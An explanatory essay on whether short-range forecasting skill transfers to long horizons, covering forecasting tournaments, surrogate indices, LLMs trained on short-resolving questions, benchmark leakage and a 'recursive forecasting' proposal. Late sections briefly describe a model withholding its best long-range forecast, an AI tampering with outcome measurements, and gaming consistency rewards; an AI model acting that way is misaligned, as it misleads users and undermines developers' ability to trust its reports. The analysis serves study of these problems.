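In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, most of which resolved within months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade, did little to change either group's views.

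By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Agreement about the long run among the more accurate forecasters might have helped settle the dispute, but these correlations show no sign of it. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

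The institute compared short-range accuracy with long-range *beliefs*, and nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. The result therefore doesn't prove that short-range skill fails to transfer to long-range questions. The correlation could be zero even if the most accurate forecasters today are also the most accurate about 2100. For example, the average estimate of a risk might be about right, with the less skilled forecasters scattered evenly above and below it. More accurate forecasters would then give estimates closer to the middle, a pattern that a correlation with high or low estimates wouldn't detect.

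The test also couldn't have detected a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so any correlation between roughly −0.15 and 0.15 is statistically insignificant. Luck in people's scores also weakens the measured correlation. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and beliefs would be measured as 0.27 × √0.3 ≈ 0.15. The result does count against a strong tendency for the more accurate forecasters to be optimists or pessimists.

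An overall score also combines subjects on which different forecasters did better. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters came closer on the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram. They had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Someone interested in AI risk might reasonably give the AI questions more weight. But the questions about AI benchmarks mostly tested one thing, how fast AI would improve, and a forecaster who got that right could still be wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

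Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about variables that change slowly and about unlikely events that didn't happen. Tetlock's nuclear forecasters also did no better than the no-change rule at five years, but they beat it comfortably at ten. A short-range test on a slowly changing variable may therefore miss real long-range skill.

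Combining forecasts worked well in both studies. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no sign that it beat extending the trend. In Tetlock's data, combining forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that range, a simple average was slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to pool people's separate knowledge, but the elaborate method did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters disagree about the next few years partly because they know different things, but that their disagreements about the next 25 may be mostly noise.

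The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

### Predicting the long-term effect of a decision

Governments often need to know what a policy will do in twenty years, which requires predicting the response to changed conditions. A writer on a World Bank blog gives the example of schooling, where researchers typically report that a programme raised test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, but we really want to know whether the children will find better jobs as adults.

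Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to estimate such effects early. It needs two sets of data. The first comes from the experiment and records who received the treatment, along with their short-term outcomes S, such as test scores and attendance. The second covers other people, whom researchers followed for long enough to record both S and the long-term outcome Y, such as income at 40. From the second set, the researchers estimate

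h(S) = E[Y | S],

the average long-term outcome for people with short-term outcomes S. This is the *surrogate index*. They then calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group is the estimated long-term effect.

The central assumption is that among people with the same measured short-term outcomes, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on who received the treatment, so the whole long-term effect has to run through those short-term outcomes. The idea comes from medicine. Athey and colleagues note that cancer researchers use tumour size as a substitute for mortality. A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart would violate the assumption.

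Suppose a programme raises a child's test score by 1 point, and each point raises later income by 2 units. The extra lessons also leave less time for friends, which nobody measures, and this lowers later income by 1.5. The index predicts a gain of 2, but the true gain is 0.5. If that loss were 2.5, the programme would reduce income overall, and the index would still predict a gain of 2. A larger experiment would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Measuring the children's friendships as well could correct it, which is one reason to combine many short-term outcomes.

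The relation between S and Y must also be the same for the people in the experiment as for those in the older data. Children with high scores often have richer parents, so in the older data each extra point might go with 3 more units of income, even if raising a child's score by a point adds only 2. People who are 40 today also sat their school tests decades ago. If employers now value different skills, the index will estimate the effect in the old labour market.

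### Tests of the surrogate index

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at several sites in California with nine years of results. They found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on average employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate from all nine years. Matching that precision without the method would take about 2.4 times as many participants. The six-quarter estimate is more precise because it leaves out variation from later illnesses, layoffs and house moves that early employment can't predict. But its standard error doesn't include any bias from a false assumption.

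This was a favourable test because early employment predicts later employment more directly than a test score predicts income. The researchers also already had the nine-year results when they concluded that six quarters were enough. Someone running the experiment in its sixth quarter wouldn't have known whether to stop or wait for another year of data.

In a broader test, economists compared surrogate estimates with the known long-run results of nine randomised trials in developing countries. The surrogate estimates were more precise than direct ones but tended to be too low, as we would expect if some of the programmes' benefits did not come through the outcomes that researchers measured early.

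Researchers can check some of the assumptions as more outcomes arrive. For example, they can build an index from the first year's results and see whether it correctly predicts the treatment's effect in the third year. This check would detect a side effect that appears in the second year, but not one that appears in the fifteenth.

### When short-range forecasts are enough

During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster. Statisticians in his group found that the forecasts for the following month were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop producing them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

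The general might have done better with good short-range forecasts and a plan he could revise. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) summarises a model that the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen built to work out when this is true. In the model, a planner does well when the current plan fits current conditions. In every period the planner receives new forecasts for every horizon and can change the plan, at a cost that rises faster than the size of the change. They find that accurate short-range forecasts are much more valuable than long-range ones when this cost is low, and that this can still be true when it is high.

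For example, suppose that changing a plan by k units costs k², and that the ideal plan shifts by one unit a year for ten years. A planner with perfect one-year forecasts makes ten one-unit changes, at a total cost of 10. Knowing all ten years in advance would not reduce that cost if the plan had to be ideal every year. But if the ideal plan stays the same for nine years and then jumps by ten units, the planner with one-year forecasts can keep up only at a cost of 100. With ten years' warning, the planner could spread the change out at a cost of 10, plus the cost of a plan that fits badly in the meantime. So a long-range forecast is most valuable when conditions will change abruptly and late changes of plan are expensive.

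Short-range forecasts have the further advantage that planners can keep checking them, even as the climate changes.

But some decisions offer only one chance. A farmer can't switch crops after planting if the summer turns out dry, so the farmer needs a forecast for the whole season at planting time. A town that can raise its sea wall every decade can mostly rely on forecasts for the next decade or two, but a town that must lay foundations now for a wall meant to last a century needs to know roughly how high the sea could rise in that time. Short-range forecasts also can't replace long-range ones when harm arrives long after its cause. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit today will still be warming the planet centuries from now, and by the time a one-year forecast shows the damage, it will be too late to prevent it by emitting less.

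## Language models trained on questions that resolve soon

Developers can now train a language model on more forecasting questions than a person could answer in a lifetime, and in 2026 AI systems began to beat skilled people in forecasting contests. But nearly all the questions available for training or scoring these systems resolve within months.

### Training on dated questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability p. Its reward was

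R = −(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared difference is called the *Brier score*. It is the measure that Tetlock's team used, on which a constant 50% scores 0.25. Training then made the kinds of answer that earned higher rewards more likely, a method called reinforcement learning.

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by giving the true probability. If the true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better, and this is lowest when p = q. A simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, lacks this property, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that it should make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model answers yes or no at random, choosing yes with the probability it assigns to the event. If it assigns 60%, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 ×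 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it assigns 100%, it is right 60% of the time, so it gets a higher average reward by being overconfident.

Even when the reward is the Brier score, the training procedure can make a model overconfident. GRPO, a standard procedure, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model sometimes forecasts 99% instead. This improves the Brier score by about 0.01 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.17 when it doesn't. The rare large loss should outweigh the frequent small gains. But after the division, a gain and a loss count about equally, so nine gains outweigh one loss and the model learns to make forecasts that are too extreme. When Turtel and colleagues used this procedure, 39.3% of the forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without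 the division.

The team's best version also trained on 100,000 computer-generated questions. Combining seven of its answers gave a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Market prices were still much more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

Those scores are averages over all the test questions, and the horizons can't have been long, because every test forecast had to come after the last training question resolved and every test question had to be due to close before the researchers built the dataset. One of the questions they quote is whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference that same day.

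Newer methods get more training out of each event. *AlphaBet* (2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates and adds up the scores. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model every day on live questions, and the model's forecasts improved over successive days. But each reward still depends on the outcome, so a five-year question asked today would produce no reward until 2031.

No study seems to train a language model on questions that resolve soon and then score it at horizons of years. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers haven't yet tested easier kinds of transfer either. For example, one model was trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from the news, but nobody had tested it in an expert tournament or with real money.

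### How far ahead the winning systems looked

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for current information and combines forecasts from several language models.

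ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but this result covers only forecasts of a few weeks. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, when only the 7-day and 30-day dates in the original design have come due. In a forum analysis of the benchmark, Dominus (2026) examined the Cassi entry dated 10 May 2026, so none of that entry's 90-day forecasts could have come due by the end of July.

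The comparison with people is also indirect. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so they and the new systems faced different questions. To compare them, the benchmark subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

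Some of the systems' accuracy may also come from market prices set by people. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast next month's events, but there are very few active markets on events in 2036.

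On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours. The cup covers events only up to four months ahead, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head tests.

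The systems are clearly good at questions that resolve within a few months, but Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the newspaper that he thinks people still forecast better over periods of years. According to the newspaper, competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

### Accuracy as the horizon grows

Comparing Brier scores across horizons can mislead, as the earthquake example showed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) recommends comparing each forecast with the market price at the same moment. Where there is no market, a simple rule can serve as the baseline.

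General-purpose language models often lose their advantage over such a rule quickly as the horizon grows. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) gave models the past values of numerical series and compared their predictions with a rule that repeats the last season. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both beat the rule at short horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.1% worse than the rule at medium horizons and 4.9% worse at long ones, and Opus 4.8 also lost its lead. Models built specifically for time series beat the rule at every horizon.

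*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) found a similar reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower scaled error than the best time-series model over the first three steps of a forecast (0.367 versus 0.434), but a higher one over all twelve (1.043 versus 0.898). Choosing between the two models by their first three steps would therefore have meant picking the worse one for twelve. The paper attributes the reversal to language models starting at a reasonable level and then inventing trends.

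Questions about events are harder to test over long periods, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. Language models read a report on the state of the game at turn 60 and answered questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities. The researchers had already played the games out, so they could score every answer immediately.

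The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer horizons, the models therefore did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. The errors in their numerical forecasts were almost five times as large at 210 turns as at 30. In a companion analysis of forecasts of how much gold a civilisation would have, about half the outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the model's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

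These models had no training in forecasting the game at short range, so the experiment measures how accuracy declines with range, not whether short-range training transfers to longer forecasts. Researchers could use the same set-up to test transfer by training a model on thousands of 30-turn questions and scoring it on 210-turn ones. Even a good result would leave some doubt about the real world, because computer opponents that follow fixed rules are probably more predictable than governments.

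The game can also test the response to changed conditions. Lee and colleagues reload a saved game, give one civilisation 500 extra gold or a new form of government, and play it again. This is harder outside a game. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on how one event would change the chance of another, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether today's systems are better at this than an average smart person.

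### Leakage in backtests

Researchers could in principle use backtests to get long-range results without waiting years, but if they ask a model in 2026 to forecast 2020, its training data already includes text about 2020.

Giving the model only old documents doesn't solve this, because the answer may be stored in the network. Developers publish a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its main training data end, but Karger and colleagues caution that these dates are estimates and that later stages of training can add newer facts.

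Search is another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues show that limiting a search engine to pages from before a given date may not prevent it. One such search returned an old article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. A forecaster who saw that article near the top of the results would have had a hint of those events.

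Questions written from news reports can also leak information about outcomes. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists write less about it afterwards, so a program that turns articles into questions will produce fewer about how the company fares that year, even though forecasters in 2024 might reasonably have been asked many. The backtest then contains too many companies that survived.

Small leaks of later information matter because the differences between forecasters are small. The trained Polymarket model's Brier score was 0.012 better than o1's. If leaks gave a model with a true score of 0.20 the answers to 6% of the questions, its score would improve by the same amount. Turtel and colleagues therefore used o3, another OpenAI model, to find questions whose headlines revealed later information, and dropped them. They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because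 repeated passes taught the model what had happened instead of how to forecast.

Leakage is a worse problem at long range. A backtest from 2025 to 2026 has to exclude one year of text, while one from 2016 to 2026 has to exclude ten. Leakage may therefore make long forecasts look more accurate than they are, by a wider margin than it does for short ones.

It may be possible to get a model to ignore what it knows. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked in language models for patterns of activity associated with awareness of dates and with use of later knowledge. Changing the patterns that seemed to represent use of later knowledge had no effect, but strengthening the date-awareness patterns substantially reduced that use. This is a promising way to reduce leakage, though the leakage that remains could still be larger than 0.012.

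A cleaner method is to use events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, which its original training data can't describe. Suppose those data end in January 2026 and the developer trains the model on forecasting questions in October. The developer then has nine months of outcomes and can produce many thousands of questions from them automatically. One-month questions can start at any point in the first eight months, but nine-month questions can start only at the cutoff, and no one-year questions will have resolved yet.

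To get longer horizons, a developer could train a new model only on text from before 2022, which would leave more than four years of outcomes. But those years would provide only one independent four-year period, with one pandemic recovery and one wave of AI investment. The model would also have much less text to learn from than a current one, so its results might not apply to the systems people use. Training on events after the cutoff is a good way to improve forecasts months ahead, but it doesn't provide decades of outcomes to learn from.

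### Inability or the wrong incentive

People already use these systems to forecast distant events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and nobody measures the rate of colds well enough to confirm a halving.

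These are sensible reasons, but a good explanation is weak evidence that 7% is about right. The forecast could be bad because the system can't forecast 14 years ahead, or because it has learned to give answers that look good to questions like this, even though it could make a better forecast.

Even a knowledgeable model can forecast poorly at long range, because it can learn habits that work at short range and fail later. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), an essay on human forecasters, gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than people think. This assumption is usually right about the next month but can be badly wrong about the next twenty years. A model rewarded on thousands of one-month questions is likely to acquire this habit.

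The other failure occurs in Arun's story about Requiem, which had the knowledge it needed but received no extra reward for using it on questions about the distant future. This is an example of what Christiano calls inaccessible information.

The two failures look the same from outside. In both cases, the model has an excellent short-range record and gives a fluent long-range answer that can't be shown wrong for years. More tests at one month won't distinguish them, because both kinds of model pass. Even a sharp drop in accuracy just beyond the training horizon would fit either explanation, because the model's training data also ends there.

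One clue Arun mentions is that Requiem went wrong even on intermediate questions that it could have answered well if asked them separately. A user could check for this before November. If the August answer about the election assumes that a candidate will lead the polls in September, the user can ask about September directly. A one-month forecast that contradicts the assumption suggests that the model didn't use what it had learned when it answered the election question. If the two agree, the model may still have left out something else, or both answers may be wrong.

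Another test is to change the prompt and see whether accuracy improves. In the twelve-step experiment, giving Opus 4.6 written guidance cut its error from 1.043 to 0.785 without any retraining, so the model could forecast better than it did by default. But this doesn't cleanly separate the two failures, because some of the improvement may have come from new knowledge. The researchers had developed the guidance through earlier forecasting rounds, and it contained lessons such as not extending a trend too far.

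### Recursive forecasting

Arun proposes *recursive forecasting* for a model that can forecast well but has the wrong incentive. The developer breaks the distant question into a chain of short-range ones. In August, the model predicts what its September forecast will be. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election result. The developer scores each forecast against the next one, and the last against the actual result.

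Suppose the question is whether a certain candidate will win, and she does:

| Date | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.60 | 0.70, the September forecast | 0.01 |
| 7 September | 0.70 | 0.55, the October forecast | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | 0.55 | 1, because she won | 0.2025 |

If the developer had scored the August forecast directly against the result, the error would have been (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, available only after three months. In the chain, the error is 0.01 and is available after one month. A model that maximizes only the next month's rewards therefore has an incentive to answer the August question carefully.

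The chain of forecasts should still target the event itself, because the best forecast of a good later forecast is also the best forecast of the event. The October model has to predict the election, the September model has to predict October's forecast, and the August model has to predict September's. If the August model expects that the evidence in September is equally likely to justify 0.50 or 0.70, it should forecast 0.60. Arun argues that if the August model could predict a mistake in September's forecast, the September model could also detect it and would have an incentive to avoid it. This assumes that the later model is at least as good at detecting the mistake.

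The idea resembles *temporal-difference learning*, an established method of reinforcement learning that also trains each estimate on the next one. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the August forecast of 0.60 and V(s′) is the September forecast of 0.70. The immediate reward r is 0 because nobody has voted yet, and γ is 1 because later results count in full. α sets how far each update moves the forecast. With α = 0.1, the August forecast moves from 0.60 to 0.61.

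Temporal-difference learning normally teaches a system to do something it can't yet do, whereas Arun mainly wants to give an already capable model a reason to try. If the model lacks only the incentive, explaining the arrangement to it might be enough, even before any training. If it can't forecast well, the explanation won't help, though training on many completed chains might gradually improve its forecasts.

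An error that enters at every link can accumulate. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.50 and each link adds an error of 0.02. The last forecast is 0.52. The one before it predicts that forecast and adds another 0.02, giving 0.54. After twelve links, the first forecast is 0.74, a bias of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. According to Arun, this kind of bias grows in proportion to the number of links under the Brier score, but exponentially under a score based on logarithms. Other errors enter only once. If the model doesn't understand the election, that limits the accuracy of the final forecast, but a longer chain needn't make the forecast worse.

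Training should correct a repeated bias, because the forecast at each link is on average 0.02 above the next one. If forecasts typically move by 0.10 a month, about 100 independent links are enough to detect that gap, with a standard error of 0.01. This is an advantage over direct forecasts, because each link produces a result within a month even when the event is ten years away.

But the links can't reveal an error that stays the same from month to month. If all of a model's forecasts about 2036 are 0.24 too high, each one agrees with the next. The error shows up only near the end of the chain, when a forecast is compared with an outcome. Recursive forecasting therefore can't replace long-range outcomes when a model is wrong about slow change.

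Arun states several further conditions:

- The developers must be able to measure the final outcome and keep control of the reward until then. An AI that could tamper with the measurement would have an incentive to predict the tampered result.
- The forecast must not change the outcome much. Arun imagines AI companies reading a forecast that their competitors will speed up, and speeding up themselves, which makes the forecast true.
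- Nobody should train another AI to make the forecasts come out well, since that AI could learn to mislead the forecaster or tamper with the measurements.
- The model has to believe that the developers will actually carry out the later steps.
- The model must want reward soon after it answers. If it mainly wants to please the user, the chain gives it no reason to change.

The belief condition is especially hard to meet for long forecasts. The user needs the answer in August, before any link in the chain has produced a reward. A ten-year forecast would need 120 monthly links, and developers would replace the model many times in that period. A model answering today would have to expect its developers to still be running the chain next month, and predict its successors' forecasts.

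The post reports no experiment, so this is still a proposal. In a modest first test, researchers could train a model on one-month questions, ask it six-month questions both directly and through a chain, and compare the results after six months. If the chain did much better with the same information, that would be good evidence that the incentive caused the weaker direct forecasts. If both did badly, either the model couldn't forecast that far or it didn't respond to the new incentive.

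### Consistency checks

Forecasts of related events constrain one another, so some mistakes can be found before any outcome is known. If a model gives a 30% chance that a treaty will be signed by 2030 and a 25% chance that it will be signed by 2035, at least one number is wrong. For a similar purpose, Karger and colleagues built half of the questions in ForecastBench's original set by pairing two events and asking for the probability of every combination. For example, the chance of a recession with a stock market record plus the chance of a recession without one must equal the chance of a recession.

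Researchers can also check forecasts of one event made on different dates. If a forecaster starts at p and is calibrated throughout, the squared changes, including the final jump to the outcome, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For the election chain this is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the three squared changes add up to 0.235. A single chain is very weak evidence, but if the totals over many chains were far higher than expected, the model would probably be overreacting to news. The check also works before the outcome is known if the researcher replaces the squared final jump with q(1 − q), where q is the latest forecast.

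Checking a model's forecasts for contradictions can reveal errors, but forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a model estimates that a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance each year, when the true figure is 5%. It forecasts 1% for one year and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% for ten. These forecasts are consistent, but the true ten-year chance is about 40%. A short-range test could easily miss the error, since 20 independent one-year questions would all resolve "no" 36% of the time even at the true rate.

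Rewarding a model for consistency can make a consistency check less useful. A model that gives 30% by 2030 and 25% by 2035 can remove the contradiction by answering 27% to both, without learning anything about the treaty. For this reason, Arun considers the final comparison with the outcome essential in recursive forecasting. Without it, a model could answer 0.30 at every link and get a perfect score each time.
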